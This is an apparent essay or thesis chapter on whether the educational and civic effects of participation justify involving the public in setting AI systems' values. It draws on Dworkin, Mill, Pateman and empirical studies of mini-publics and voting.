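# Participation's good effects as outcomes: can they justify public involvement in setting AI values?

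## Outcome-based legitimacy and what counts as an outcome

Political philosophers call power legitimate when its holders have a right to it, but they disagree about where that right comes from. On one account, rulers earn it by ruling well. On another, it depends on how they make decisions, above all on whether the people who live under those decisions have a say. Philosophers developed both accounts with states and elections in mind, but the same dispute now arises over companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). These companies engage in AI value-setting when they decide which values, priorities and limits to train their systems to follow.

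Taking part in a decision can change the participants. They may learn about the issue, gain confidence, or come to trust the institution that consulted them. These changes are outcomes of participation, even though they do not depend on what is decided. They might therefore give someone who cares only about outcomes a reason to involve the public in setting AI values.

### Instrumentalism and proceduralism

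Suppose a company writes excellent values for its AI system without consulting anyone outside the company. The system is honest, refuses to help with serious crimes, and treats people of different faiths and political parties evenly. Did the company do anything wrong?

Instrumentalism is the view that a way of exercising power can be justified only by the quality of its results, compared with the alternatives. An instrumentalist would not fault a company for setting its AI's values without the public, provided that no other process would have brought better results. Proceduralism is the view that some ways of deciding are right or wrong in themselves, whatever their results. A proceduralist may well fault the company, even if a public vote would have approved every line of the document that sets out those values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy similarly distinguishes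 judging a method of decision by its outcomes, compared with those of other methods, from judging it by qualities inherent in the method, such as fairness.

Instrumentalists apply their test to everyone's power, including the public's. Ahlstrom-Vij (2021), in *Why we should stop fetishizing democracy*, cites the philosopher Richard Arneson's view that a person has a moral right to political power only to the extent that granting it leads to the best consequences overall. Ahlstrom-Vij describes democracy as a "social technology" that deserves support if it is at least comparatively good at bringing about good things. One of his examples is Amartya Sen's finding that famines tend not to happen in democracies. But if a company's own staff can write good values unaided, this view seems to leave the public with nothing to contribute.

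### Who sets AI values now

The value-setter is whoever makes these decisions, at present mostly the company that develops the system. Several companies now publish their decisions in a document. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) defines an AI constitution as, at minimum, a description of an AI system's intended values and behaviour. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, but he spoke for himself. Developers can give such a document to a model as instructions, but he thinks its more important use is in creating and grading the model's training data, so a change of wording can change how the system behaves.

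Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call the document the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, expect to revise it, and thank external reviewers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen names on the list of reviewers, two of them members of the Catholic clergy. The reviewers also included a California judge and two people who teach law at Harvard, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One of the two, Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic has been open that the document is not a constitution in the law-school sense, one "flowing from the governed".

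OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first released in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an open internal process in which any employee may comment or propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and staff from many departments approve the final version. OpenAI says public feedback has also prompted many changes, including feedback from exercises it ran to gather "democratic inputs". It concedes that intelligence alone cannot settle the document's content, because it does not tell anyone which ethical trade-offs to make.

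Microsoft joined them on 14 September 2026 with a 37-page draft code of conduct (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code will apply to the company's in-house MAI models (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*), but Microsoft does not yet train models on it. Before releasing the draft, the company consulted experts and business leaders and held focus groups with members of the public (ITPro, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). It then opened a six-week public consultation, and it plans to publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide models from 2027.

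None of the three is quite like the silent company in the example. All of them use some public input, if that term covers any organised way for people outside the company to shape these decisions, from surveys to citizens' assemblies. But company staff decide what to do with the outsiders' advice.

### Dworkin's two kinds of consequence

The instrumentalist's verdict on the silent company depends on which results count. If only the effects of the values themselves count, and the values are as good as anyone could make them, the instrumentalist has no objection to the company. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also counted other kinds of results.

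In "What Is Equality? Part 4" (1987), an article on political equality, Dworkin contrasts two ways of judging how democratic a political system is. On a "detached" conception, one considers only the system's inputs, specifically whether it distributes political power equally. On a "dependent" conception, which Dworkin prefers, one considers outcomes and favors whichever system is most likely to bring the best consequences. Latham (2018) reconstructs the article's argument in *Dworkin's Incomplete Interpretation of Democracy*.

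Dworkin's consequences, however, include more than the content of laws. He counts "distributive" consequences, such as tax rates, public spending, and the rules of property and contract. He also counts "participatory" consequences, which "flow from the character and distribution of political activity itself". In AI value-setting, distributive consequences correspond to what can be called decision effects, the good or bad results of the chosen values. Participatory effects are the good or bad results of people taking part, or being able to, regardless of the decision.

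Dworkin divides the participatory consequences into three kinds. The symbolic kind confirms each citizen's standing as free and equal, and he links it to the equal vote. He thinks this link is an accident of history. One can imagine a society where people gain votes as they grow older, or by completing a course of study open to all, and nobody takes the difference as contempt. But in a country with the history of the United States, an unequal vote would be an insult. If Dworkin is right, nobody can tell from first principles whether a company insults the public by writing AI values without consulting it. That depends on how people interpret the lack of consultation, and societies have had little time to form a shared understanding of it.

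The agency benefit arises when politics connects with people's own moral lives, so that they can act in public on their convictions about right and wrong. Dworkin thinks this requires freedom of expression and enough access to influential media for each person to have a fair chance of persuading others. Latham adds that political acts provide this benefit only because they have practical effects. Citizens vote to decide things, and a purely ceremonial election would not show them the same respect.

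The communal kind is the benefit of belonging to a community that governs itself. Dworkin borrows John Rawls's picture of an orchestra, whose members all intend to contribute to one performance and can all share the credit for it. Dworkin's later essay *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* contrasts this "communal" idea of democracy, in which the people act together as a unit, with a "statistical" one, in which individuals each act on their own. Under the communal idea, a voter on the losing side can still regard the decision as partly hers.

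Dworkin uses these consequences to rule out some political arrangements, rather than adding them up. He starts from equal political impact for all and allows a departure only if it does not grossly violate any of the participatory values and there is good reason to think it would considerably improve decisions. He thinks judicial review, in which a handful of judges can overrule a policy that most citizens support, meets the first condition because it shows no contempt for any group, gives citizens a forum in which to argue, and protects everyone's membership of the community. Whether it also improves decisions varies from place to place.

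An instrumentalist about AI values can adopt Dworkin's list without his filter, but then has to treat the items as effects on people that vary in amount and can be weighed against the quality of the decision.

### The argument, premise by premise

With that change, the case for counting participatory effects runs as follows:

1. Only the quality of its results, compared with the alternatives, can justify a way of exercising power.
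2. The results of a way of exercising power include its effects on the people who live under it.
3. Taking part in a decision, or being able to, has good effects on people.
4. So those effects count in favour of giving people a say.

The first premise is instrumentalism. A proceduralist will reject it but can still accept the conclusion, since most proceduralists agree that participation also does some good.

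The results of a power plausibly include its effects on the governed, whether they come from the decisions themselves or from how those decisions are made. Someone might instead count only what the holder of the power decides, and treat anything that happens to people along the way as a side effect with no bearing on legitimacy. This narrow reading is hard to defend. Suppose two operations cure the same disease equally often, but one leaves patients in pain for a month. Nobody would tell the surgeon to ignore the pain because it comes from the method and not the cure. Similarly, the effects of a way of exercising power matter when choosing whether to adopt it. An instrumentalist who counts a gain in someone's wellbeing when good values cause it has no evident ground for ignoring an equal gain caused by the process of setting those values.

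The claim that participation has good effects is empirical, so evidence could overturn it. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill held that taking part in public business improves people's characters, but one can just as easily imagine someone leaving a public meeting angrier and no wiser.

The conclusion is also modest. The effects "count in favour", which leaves open how much they weigh and what stands on the other side.

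### The comparison in symbols

To settle whether public input is worth having, an instrumentalist has to compare it with something. The fair rival is the best process without participation. Comparing it with a careless company would be too easy, since a more careful company might do as well without the public. Write G for the net gain from public input:

**G = ΔQ + (N × g) + (M × h) − C**

Each term stands for a difference between the process with public input and its best rival:

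- **ΔQ** is the change in decision quality: how much better or worse the decision effects are when the public has a say.
- **N** is the number of people who take part, and **g** is the average gain to each of them from doing so.
- **M** is the number of people who do not take part but whom the exercise still reaches, for instance because they hear of it and trust the result more. The average gain to each of them is **h**.
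- **C** is the extra cost, in money and in everybody's time.

If G is above zero, outcomes favour public input. The terms g and h are participatory effects, and any of ΔQ, g and h can be negative. The plain sum counts a gain the same whoever receives it, but an instrumentalist who cares about equality, as Dworkin did, could give more weight to gains for people who start with less.

If people trust an AI system more because its values are better, that trust belongs in ΔQ and should not be counted again as a participatory effect. The participatory effects are the differences public involvement would make to people's lives even if the company would have ended up with the same document, word for word, without it.

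ΔQ also covers a different outcome-based reason for public input. Outsiders with real influence can catch a company's mistakes and stop it from writing values that serve itself. This may be a strong reason, but it works through the content of the values, so it needs its own evidence and would hold even if participation did nothing for the participants. ΔQ is also hard to measure, because people disagree about what good values are, and a value-setter that evaluates its own work will tend to find that the public had little to add.

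This example uses invented figures to show how the terms combine, with one good day in one person's life as the unit. A company invites 1,000 people to help write its values, and each gains the equivalent of five good days, for a total of 5,000. Another million people hear about it and gain a hundredth of a day each, for a total of 10,000. The money spent on the exercise could have bought 4,000 good days elsewhere, and the values come out no better and no worse. G is therefore 5,000 + 10,000 − 4,000 = 11,000, and the company should go ahead.

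If 100 million people use the system and public involvement makes its values very slightly worse, by a thousandth of a good day per user, ΔQ becomes −100,000 and G falls to −89,000. An equally small improvement would raise G to 111,000. With that many users, small differences in decision quality can outweigh everything else in the sum. An instrumentalist who bases the case on participatory effects therefore has to show that those effects are large, that they reach a great many non-participants, or that public input leaves decision quality roughly unchanged.

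A company cannot guarantee this last condition by giving the public almost no influence. If Latham is right that the agency benefit depends on real influence, participants gain it only where their contribution can change the result, for better or worse. A consultation that could never change the document would keep ΔQ at zero, but it would also tend to shrink g, at least once people found out.

### Substitutes

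A substitute is another way of getting the same benefit without giving people a say in the decision at hand. Substitutes matter because every term in the sum is a difference between two processes, so a benefit that the rival process can also deliver cancels out.

In the invented case, the company could write the values alone and pay for a good course on AI and ethics for the same 1,000 people. Suppose the course costs 1,000 and gives each of them four of the five good days. Compared with this alternative, the exercise gives each participant only one more good day and costs 3,000 more, so G falls from 11,000 to 8,000. Suppose also that the company could reassure the million onlookers just as well by publishing its draft with full reasons, at almost no cost. Then h is zero and G is −2,000. The participants' lives still improve in this last version, but that improvement is no reason to give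 them a say.

The symbolic benefit of participation looks especially easy to achieve in other ways. Li (2022), in *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage*, compares it with the colour of mourning clothes. Black shows respect at a funeral by convention, and red could have served as well. Li grants that other rituals, or a just distribution of resources, could also express equal standing. But votes feed into laws that the state enforces, so citizens may ask what justifies the arrangement, and "people feel like it" is no answer. He concludes that equal suffrage needs a more substantial ground than its symbolism, not that it is dispensable. An instrumentalist can draw a narrower lesson. If a value-setter could convey equal respect in some other way, the benefit of conveying it does not by itself support giving the public a say over AI values.

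Proceduralists face a similar problem. Beckman (2021) notes in *Democracy* that drawing lots or taking turns would also give everyone an equal chance to influence a decision, so anyone who values democracy for its fairness has to explain why no other fair procedure will do.

Other benefits are harder to replace. A lecture cannot give a person the knowledge that she helped to decide something important. But that decision need not be about the values of an AI system, and she might gain as much from a seat on a town's budget committee. A benefit supports giving people a say in setting AI values in particular only if it depends on influence over that decision, or is at least easier to produce there than anywhere else.

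Which substitutes belong in the comparison is less clear. A strict instrumentalist would include anything feasible, even a course that no one will ever fund. A company choosing its own process should do the same, because it could fund the course itself. Citizens judging the company from outside, however, can reasonably compare public input with what the company is likely to do otherwise. If that is nothing, the cancelled benefits count again. Two people could therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about G.

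### Does this turn instrumentalism into proceduralism?

This view may seem to be just a form of proceduralism. If an instrumentalist can count "being treated as an equal" or "sharing in authorship" as outcomes, it seems she can also count "having been consulted." A company that consulted no one would then produce a bad outcome by definition, and the two views would no longer differ.

Latham argues against Dworkin that the symbolic, agency and communal values are not consequences in the ordinary empirical sense, because one cannot separate them from the practice that gives rise to them. Democracy expresses or honours equality, and it is misleading to say that it produces equality in the way that a tax produces revenue.

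This is a fair objection to Dworkin's own wording. An instrumentalist can answer it by being stricter about what counts as a participatory effect. Something counts only if one can describe it without mentioning the procedure, and only if the procedure could take place without it. A person's knowledge, her confidence in her own judgement and her willingness to comply with a rule all meet that test. The fact that an equal vote expresses equality does not, because it holds wherever there is an equal vote and people understand it in that way. Instrumentalists can still count any feelings and habits the vote produces, while leaving that fact to proceduralists for their own case.

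Beckman takes a similar view in his survey of democratic theory. He grants that arguments from the educative effects of participation, such as Mill's, don't fit neatly into the usual division between instrumental and non-instrumental arguments, since they do not appeal to how well democracy performs. But he doubts that valuing an activity for its by-products counts as valuing it non-instrumentally.

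Suppose careful studies found that people who help to write AI values become no better informed or more confident, that nobody trusts the system more, and that the values are no better. Instrumentalists would then lose their case for public input, but proceduralists would not, because their case does not depend on these effects.

A subtler form of the worry is that some effects may exist only because many people are proceduralists. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks that citizens of democracies have largely come to believe that democracy is valuable for its own sake. He regards this belief as a myth, though often a useful one, since people who hold it are less inclined to second-guess results they dislike. Similarly, people may resent a company that wrote its values alone because they think it wronged them. An instrumentalist can count the resentment as a bad effect without agreeing that the company wronged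 them, because she is only describing what their beliefs lead them to do.

Ahlstrom-Vij's method also requires counting participation's bad effects. The article responds to the philosopher Robert Talisse, who argues that constant political engagement, in societies where people mix mostly with others like themselves, makes them more extreme and less able to treat opponents as equals. Talisse wants to keep the belief in democracy's intrinsic value and make more room for life outside politics. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if Talisse is right about the damage, we should give up that belief. A public exercise in setting AI values could likewise leave its participants more hostile and more certain than before. In that case, g is negative and the participatory effects count against giving people a say.

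## Mill's argument that taking part in government improves people

John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that taking part in public business improves people, and that a government that denies them a part in it harms them, however well it rules. Talisse, by contrast, fears that too much politics makes people worse.

### Two ways to judge a government

Mill thinks good government depends above all on the people who live under it. Rules of procedure do little for justice if witnesses lie and judges take bribes. An elected parliament does little good if voters choose whoever spends the most to get elected.

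Mill therefore judges a government by how far it improves its people in intellect, virtue and practical energy, and by how well its "machinery" puts their existing good qualities to use. He summarizes these tests as "what it makes of the citizens, and what it does with them".

In the sum for G, the machinery test roughly covers decision quality (ΔQ), and the improvement test covers much of what g and h measure. The match is imperfect because Mill counts improvement twice, once as a benefit to the people improved and again because they later run public business better. If an exercise makes its participants wiser this year, decisions may improve ten years from now, and a sum that covers only the exercise leaves out that gain.

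Mill also thinks people learn from the example of good laws. In a fair tax system, for instance, every citizen can see what careful justice looks like. That lesson comes from the decision itself, whoever makes it, so it belongs in ΔQ. A company could teach the same lesson by writing excellent AI values without the public's involvement.

Commentators disagree about what kind of theory this is. Cerovac (2016), in *Plural Voting and J. S. Mill's Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, reads both tests as tests of consequences, which makes Mill entirely an instrumentalist. Aksiuto (2014), in *Beyond Utilitarianism?*, thinks education so dominates the book that its theory no longer fits the classical utilitarianism of Mill's father, James Mill, who defended representative government mainly as a way to stop rulers from taking other people's goods. Cerovac's reading seems enough here, since someone can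 give great weight to effects on character and still judge by results.

Aksiuto also complains that Mill never seriously considers a conflict between the two tests. This is fair for national government, where Mill believes that popular rule does better on both. But in his chapter on local government, he weighs them against each other. He says that less depends on how well a town is run, so the education of citizens may more often take priority over the quality of the administration.

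### The good despot

People in Mill's day often said that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. Mill supposes that the despot provides good laws, able officials, fair courts and light taxes. He notes that this is a lot to grant, since the despot would have to see everything and choose the right people for every post, with only twenty-four hours in the day. He then asks how such a government would affect everyone else.

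Mill first claims that only a few people in each generation take the trouble to think hard when the results have no prospect of practical use. Under an absolute ruler, ordinary people's views on public affairs have no such prospect, because people can at most make suggestions, and only those with an established reputation can hope that the ruler will listen. So most people stop thinking about public questions, and what they do know is like the knowledge of a craft that someone has without ever having held a tool.

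Mill thinks people's feelings shrink in the same way, because they come to care about things by doing something for them. If someone has nothing to do for his country, he will not care for it, and his attention will turn to his family and his comforts.

Many moralists praise contentment, so Mill still has to show that a passive people is a bad result. He argues that uncontented people bring about all improvement in human affairs, and that passive people are often not contented. Those who want what others have but make no effort to get it tend to resent the people who succeed. An active person also acquires patience by learning which obstacles are too great to overcome.

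Mill's evidence for the link between passivity and envy is poor. It consists largely of sketches of national character, in which he ranks "Orientals" as the most envious and southern Europeans next. The same habit of ranking peoples leads him to approve of despotism for societies he considers uncivilised. One can keep the distinction between active and passive characters without these stereotypes, but then it needs other support.

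Finally, Mill argues that a ruler who lets the people's qualities decay makes good government harder to maintain over time, because it depends on those qualities. His example is Rome, where the mild rule of the emperor Augustus prepared people to put up with his cruel successor, Tiberius. Mill thinks the Romans would probably have had the spirit to rebel if they had not first lived through two generations of comfortable subjection. He concludes that in a country "at all advanced in civilization" a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because people relax under it.

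One reply in the despot's defense is that he could educate his subjects without sharing power. Mill answers that any education worth the name makes people want to run their own affairs, and gives the example of the leading French philosophers of the eighteenth century, whom Jesuits had taught. A company might similarly pay for a good course on AI ethics instead of consulting the public. If Mill is right, either the course will teach little or its graduates will ask for a say. That shows that the course may not satisfy people for long, but not that they would learn less from it than from taking part.

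The despot could instead allow a free press, let towns manage their own business, and set up elected councils while keeping the final decision for himself. Mill admits this would remove a considerable part of the harm, but argues that sooner or later the majority will oppose him. If he gives way, he is no longer a despot. Otherwise, he must silence his people or live in permanent conflict with them. Meanwhile, everyone knows that they hold their freedoms "on sufferance".

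### The school of public spirit

Mill thought most people's working lives did little to widen their minds. Their work was routine and done to meet daily needs, and even if they had good books within reach, they had no reason to open them. A public duty could change this. He credited the popular courts and assembly of ancient Athens with raising the average citizen's intellect above that of any other people. He saw a weaker form of the same benefit in England, among lower-middle-class men who sat on juries and held parish offices.

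Mill argues that a person with a public function has to weigh interests other than his own. When claims conflict, he has to set aside his private preferences and apply principles that exist for the common good. A grocer on a jury, for example, must not base his verdict on what would be good for his shop. He usually works alongside people with more practice, who give him reasons and encourage him to care about the general interest. Mill calls this a "school of public spirit" and says that without it a neighbour is only a rival.

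The argument supports some kinds of participation much better than others, depending mainly on how much responsibility they give people. Mill values newspapers, public meetings and petitions, but he thinks they give people practice in thinking without having to act on what they think, which for most people means little more than taking in someone else's opinions. A member of a local board has to make decisions, and so cannot leave all the thinking to others.

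Mill also thinks people gain more when they take part more often. Athenians gained so much because the city called on them constantly, and English jurors, who served less often, gained far less. Still, he thinks that even rare service does some good, and that people also benefit from looking forward to full citizenship.

Mill thinks taking part in government improves people only if they have the right task and work with the right people. He warns that a board whose members pursue their own interests, with nobody watching, becomes "a school of evil instead of good". He adds that a school needs teachers as well as pupils, so every local body should include some of the best minds in the district. He thought American politics was an excellent school but excluded the people best able to teach.

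By these standards, an online survey about AI values would teach people very little, because they answer alone and briefly and carry no responsibility for the result. The standards are more nearly met by a mini-public, a small group chosen wholly or partly by lot who learn about an issue and discuss it before giving a judgement. Its members meet experts and people unlike themselves, and have to think about others who will use the system. But a mini-public may meet only once, and its members carry real responsibility only if the company acts on what they say.

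Mill's argument applies less easily to voting, because a vote takes a few minutes and requires no discussion. Mill thinks voting improves people mostly through the political discussion around it. Such discussion can teach a labourer with a monotonous job that distant events affect his own life. But speakers address the people whose decision counts, so those without a vote are like the audience in a courtroom where the lawyers speak to the jury.

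If Mill's argument is sound, a right to take part can educate even people who seldom use it, because it gives others a reason to explain things to them. A company that needed the approval of all its users would have to explain its hardest trade-offs to all of them, while one that consults 1,000 people has to explain them only to those 1,000.

### Plural voting

Mill would have given a vote to nearly every adult, women included, but he wanted some people to have more votes than others. He excluded people who could not read, write or do simple arithmetic, people who paid no taxes, and people on poor relief. University graduates, members of the professions, employers, foremen and others whose work suggested superior ability would have two or more votes. Anyone, however poor, could earn extra votes by passing an examination. Mill held that people with extra votes must never be able to outvote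 everybody else.

Mill gives several reasons against equal votes. A working-class majority with equal votes might pass laws for its own class alone. The judgement of wiser and better-informed people is worth more, so it should count for more. And a constitution that gives ignorance as much power as knowledge teaches citizens something false. This last reason is a claim about education, so Mill used the improvement test to argue against equal votes as well as for a wide franchise.

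Mill also thought that complete power stops people from learning, because a person or majority that can always get its way no longer needs to give reasons or listen to them. He thought the mind develops best in people who are strong enough to make reason prevail, "but not strong enough to prevail against ...". So partial influence may educate people best. For AI values, this would mean giving the public enough influence that the company has to answer its arguments, but not the final say.

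Scholars disagree about whether Mill's reasons fit together. If votes should be distributed to get the best results, it is unclear why the least competent voters should have even one. Miller (2003), in *J.S. Mill on Plural Voting, Competence and Participation*, answers that Mill's commitments to participation and competence both serve education. On this reading, participation educates people only when combined with competence, and plural voting is a way to combine them.

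Turner (2024), in *What justifies electoral voice?*, thinks the educational benefits of participation cannot explain everything Mill says about voting. Mill calls it a "personal injustice" to deny someone a vote, and he treats this injustice as independent of voting's benefits to character. The wrong he describes is leaving a person's voice out of decisions in which she has the same interest as other people, rather than denying her a chance to learn.

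On Turner's own account, a vote has two functions. It influences policy, which takes competence, so more competent people should have more votes. It also brings the voter's interests and point of view to parliament's attention, and because each person is the best authority on her own needs and experience, everyone must have at least one vote. Turner still considers this view instrumentalist, because both functions help to produce good government, but does not claim that it explains every remark in the book.

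Turner's objection is strong, and Miller's reading faces another difficulty. Extra votes change how much each opinion counts, but they do not bring people into conversation with each other. When Mill wants less educated people to learn from the more educated, he proposes that they serve on the same local boards.

The dispute matters to an instrumentalist about AI values because the two readings identify different kinds of benefit. If everyone should have a voice because taking part educates people, the benefit is a participatory effect, whereas informing those in power about people's interests is a decision effect. Careful interviews with users might deliver much of the second benefit, though Mill would doubt that they are enough. He thought the members of Parliament of his day sincerely wished to help working people, yet never looked at a question such as strikes through workers' eyes.

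### Tocqueville's America and Pateman's workplaces

To support his claim that voting educates people, Mill cites Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who published a study of American democracy in the 1830s. Travellers reported that every American was in some sense a patriot and a person of cultivated intelligence. According to Mill, Tocqueville had shown how closely these qualities depended on democratic institutions.

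A comparison between countries cannot settle whether taking part in government improves people. Americans may have owed their cultivated minds to their schools instead, since Mill says in the same chapter that the northern United States was probably the only place where a general education was within everyone's reach.

The political theorist Carole Pateman took up Mill's argument a century later. Many theorists after the Second World War held that democracy needs little more than leaders who compete for votes, and they took the apathy of ordinary citizens as given. Pateman (1970) replied in her Oxford thesis, *Participation and Recent Theories of Democracy*, that institutions produce this apathy. She published the argument the same year in her book *Participation and Democratic Theory*. She drew on Mill, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and the English socialist G. D. H. Cole for the hypothesis that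 taking part makes people better at it, so that a participatory system can sustain itself. But she argued that citizens need to practise somewhere familiar before they can take part in national politics. For most adults that place is work, so industry has to become democratic too.

Mill's argument is a claim about spillover, an effect of taking part that extends to the rest of people's civic lives. *Spillover effect of workplace democracy* (2022) reports that later tests of this claim have had conflicting results. Adman (2008), in *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?*, found no such effect in a survey that followed the same Swedes over time.

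Pateman's own evidence was also mixed. Ordinary workers wanted more control over their immediate jobs, and experiments showed that this was feasible. But they had little interest in higher management, even in three British firms that let them take part in it. In Yugoslavia, where the law gave workers a role at every level, she found that ordinary workers were relatively apathetic, and she drew only tentative conclusions.

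Setting the values of an AI system used by millions seems closer to higher management than to shop-floor decisions. If the pattern holds, people may care and learn more when they help decide how their own school or hospital uses AI than when they help set the system's values. Teachers who decide together what a tutoring system may do in their classrooms have real responsibility. They will live with the consequences and can revisit the decision every term. As a way to develop public spirit, this could be a better substitute for a say in the company's values than any course.

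### A benevolent company in the despot's place

Suppose that a company writes the values of its AI system as wisely as Mill's despot writes laws, and consults nobody.

The first difference is that the despot takes every public decision, while the company takes one set of decisions about one product. Its users still vote, sit on juries and argue with their local councils. Mill says that passivity follows from the idea of absolute power, which the company does not have. He also says that when something restricts people's sphere of action, their sentiments narrow "in the same proportion". By that rule, exclusion from the company's decisions should do little damage. People already live with many similar exclusions. Central bankers set interest rates and engineers draft building standards without asking most of the public, and it would be hard to blame either group for political apathy.

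People still have a reason to think about AI values when a company sets them. The subjects of Mill's despot commit a crime if they disobey him, and their opinions cannot change the law. A user of an AI system can switch to a rival, publish a criticism or press a legislator for regulation. Someone who thinks hard about how AI should behave therefore has some chance of making a difference, which is all Mill's account of motivation requires. That chance is smaller for people whose employer or school chose the system for them, and for everyone if a few companies with similar values control the market.

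The comparison becomes closer if people use AI systems in most other public activities. For example, a town councillor might ask an AI system to summarise a planning dispute while residents on both sides use the same system to write their objections. The system's priorities would then affect which considerations each of them sees. If this happened in thousands of towns, the company would influence many decisions besides its own, and people's remaining civic roles would no longer show that the exclusion is narrow.

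Companies that do consult the public resemble Mill's restrained despot. Microsoft chose to hold a six-week consultation on its draft code, and it can choose not to hold another. It may also face a small version of the despot's dilemma. If most respondents reject an important part of the draft and the company changes it, the public has gained real influence. If the company overrules them without a convincing answer, they learn that their effort made no difference, and Mill would expect fewer of them to respond next time.

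The warning about Augustus and Tiberius applies to AI values better than the claim about passivity does. Suppose the company's values serve people well for ten years. Journalists, legislators and users may lose interest in them, and then fail to notice when new owners change the document for the worse. Regular public involvement would keep some outsiders in practice at scrutinising it. Auditors and regulators could also keep watch without mass participation. Mill replies to this kind of proposal that publicity is no check if the public will not look. But a few hundred attentive people may be enough to raise the alarm, as long as others listen to them. Either way, the harm is worse future values, so it counts under ΔQ.

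Mill's rule about local government also counts against public involvement in setting AI values. He put the education of participants first where less depended on the quality of the work. A town can survive a year of badly managed drains while its residents learn to manage them. By this rule, an AI system with 100 million users is closer to national government, so the quality of the decision should more often come before the education of participants. The rule therefore gives little support to public input that makes the system's values worse, though it leaves room for input that does not.

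People might also become passive by using AI systems, whoever sets the values. On Mill's account of motivation, people develop judgement by reaching conclusions they will have to act on. Someone who asks an AI system what to think about a school closure, and then votes accordingly, skips that work. In the good despotism Mill describes, the ruler does all the thinking about collective interests for the people. A sufficiently helpful AI adviser could have a similar effect without taking power from anyone, because people would choose to hand over the thinking.

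Mill's writing also gives grounds for doubt. He blamed narrow minds on routine work and a lack of contact with better-educated people, and he thought that machinery made room for intellectual and social achievement. AI systems could take over some of the routine, and they can explain almost any subject to almost anyone. A juror who asked a tutor to explain the principles of accounting might follow a fraud trial better and argue more confidently in the jury room. But her reason to learn would come from the jury service, not the tutor.

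A say in the system's values would do little to protect people from this kind of dependence. A woman could spend a weekend helping to write the document and then let the system choose her vote. A company could also train its system, without consulting the public, to ask users for their own view before offering one. The public might insist on such a rule where a company would not, but the benefit would then come from the rule, and it would reach users who had never heard of the consultation.

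## What studies find about participation and civic capacity

Mill based his claim on ancient Athens, English juries and travellers' accounts of America, and social scientists took a long time to test it properly. *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (Gastil, Deess and colleagues, 2008) reports that by 1989 even Pateman had concluded that researchers might never establish whether taking part in one civic activity draws people further into public life. Much of the best evidence is more recent.

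Civic capacity is the knowledge, reasoning skill, concern for others and confidence that people bring to public questions. Researchers have mostly measured parts of it. They usually call the confidence "political efficacy" and divide it into internal efficacy, a person's belief that they can understand and act in politics, and external efficacy, their belief that institutions respond to people like them.

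### Keen citizens volunteer

Suppose a city holds an assembly on housing. In a survey afterwards, its members rate their political confidence at 7 out of 10, while their neighbours rate theirs at 5. The assembly may have raised the members' confidence by two points, or they may have scored 7 before it began, since confident people are more likely to accept an invitation. This is called selection bias, and it can make an assembly that had no effect on its members appear to have made them better citizens.

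People who take part in such exercises differ from those who stay away. The organisers of an online mini-public on transport in the Finnish city of Turku posted invitations to 12,000 residents, and 171 confirmed that they would take part. Participants had more education than the general public (Värttö, Jäske and colleagues, *The Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues in a Deliberative Mini-Public*). Participants in Lisbon's citizens' assembly were more likely to have white-collar jobs and had more schooling (*Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*).

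Organisers can choose a group from the volunteers that matches the population in age, sex and education, but this does not make the group typical in other ways. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) studied an Austrian assembly on wealth inequality whose organisers used a selection algorithm to balance its membership. The volunteers were still more politically engaged and more in favour of redistribution than other Austrians.

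A lottery can solve much of the self-selection problem. If an assembly has more volunteers than places and chooses among them at random, those who miss out should be about as keen as those who get in, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the assembly. This method measures the effect on people who volunteer, and can't show how the assembly would have affected people who ignored the invitation.

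To study voting, researchers can instead compare people who turned 18 just before an election with people who turned 18 just after it. Only the first group could vote, and the two groups are otherwise likely to be similar. Comparing people just on either side of a cutoff like this is called a regression discontinuity design.

A simpler method is to survey the same people before and after they take part. Comparing each person with their earlier self controls for lasting differences between people, but it can't separate the effect of an assembly from the effects of other events in the same weeks or of answering the same questions twice.

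### A hundred studies combined

The broadest evidence comes from Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs, who combined the results of 100 quantitative studies published between 1980 and 2020. Most research on participants concerns mini-publics. Taking part in one changes people's views on the policy under discussion and, on average, improves their political attitudes, knowledge, internal efficacy and reasoning skills.

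Theuwis and her colleagues found far fewer studies of other forms of participation, and they regard their findings on these forms as preliminary. Participatory processes, such as those in which residents help decide how a town spends its budget, appear to improve political attitudes and knowledge but not internal efficacy. Referendums and citizens' initiatives appear to improve knowledge and internal efficacy.

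This combined result supports Mill on mini-publics, but it is only as reliable as the studies behind it. Disslbacher and colleagues complain that most research on deliberation uses designs that cannot deal adequately with selection bias. Jacquet, Ryan and van der Does (2023), in *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations*, also warn that researchers tend to study successes and neglect failures. They blame the general bias of academic publishing and the fervent advocacy of many scholars for the procedures they study. Their warning is about claims of effects on policy, but there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't also apply to claims about participants. Studies with stronger designs therefore deserve more weight than their number suggests.

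### Voting

The evidence on voting is strong and mostly goes against Mill's view. Holbein and Rangel (2020), in *Does voting have upstream and downstream consequences?*, used exact dates of birth in large surveys from two countries to compare young people on either side of an age limit. They measured political interest, membership of organisations, social awareness and political knowledge in the run-up to an election and in the months and years after it. Gaining the right to vote and becoming subject to compulsory voting both raised turnout a great deal, but neither had a detectable effect on any of these measures.

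Holbein, Rangel and colleagues (2023), in *Is Voting Transformative?*, used two waves of an unusually large survey of young Americans and combined their results with those of all the other studies that could separate the effects of voting from existing differences between voters and nonvoters. People induced to vote were no different from similar people who had not been induced, whatever method was used.

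The paper describes this null result as precise, meaning that the data would probably have revealed even a modest effect. A small study, by contrast, may find no effect because it has too few people to detect one.

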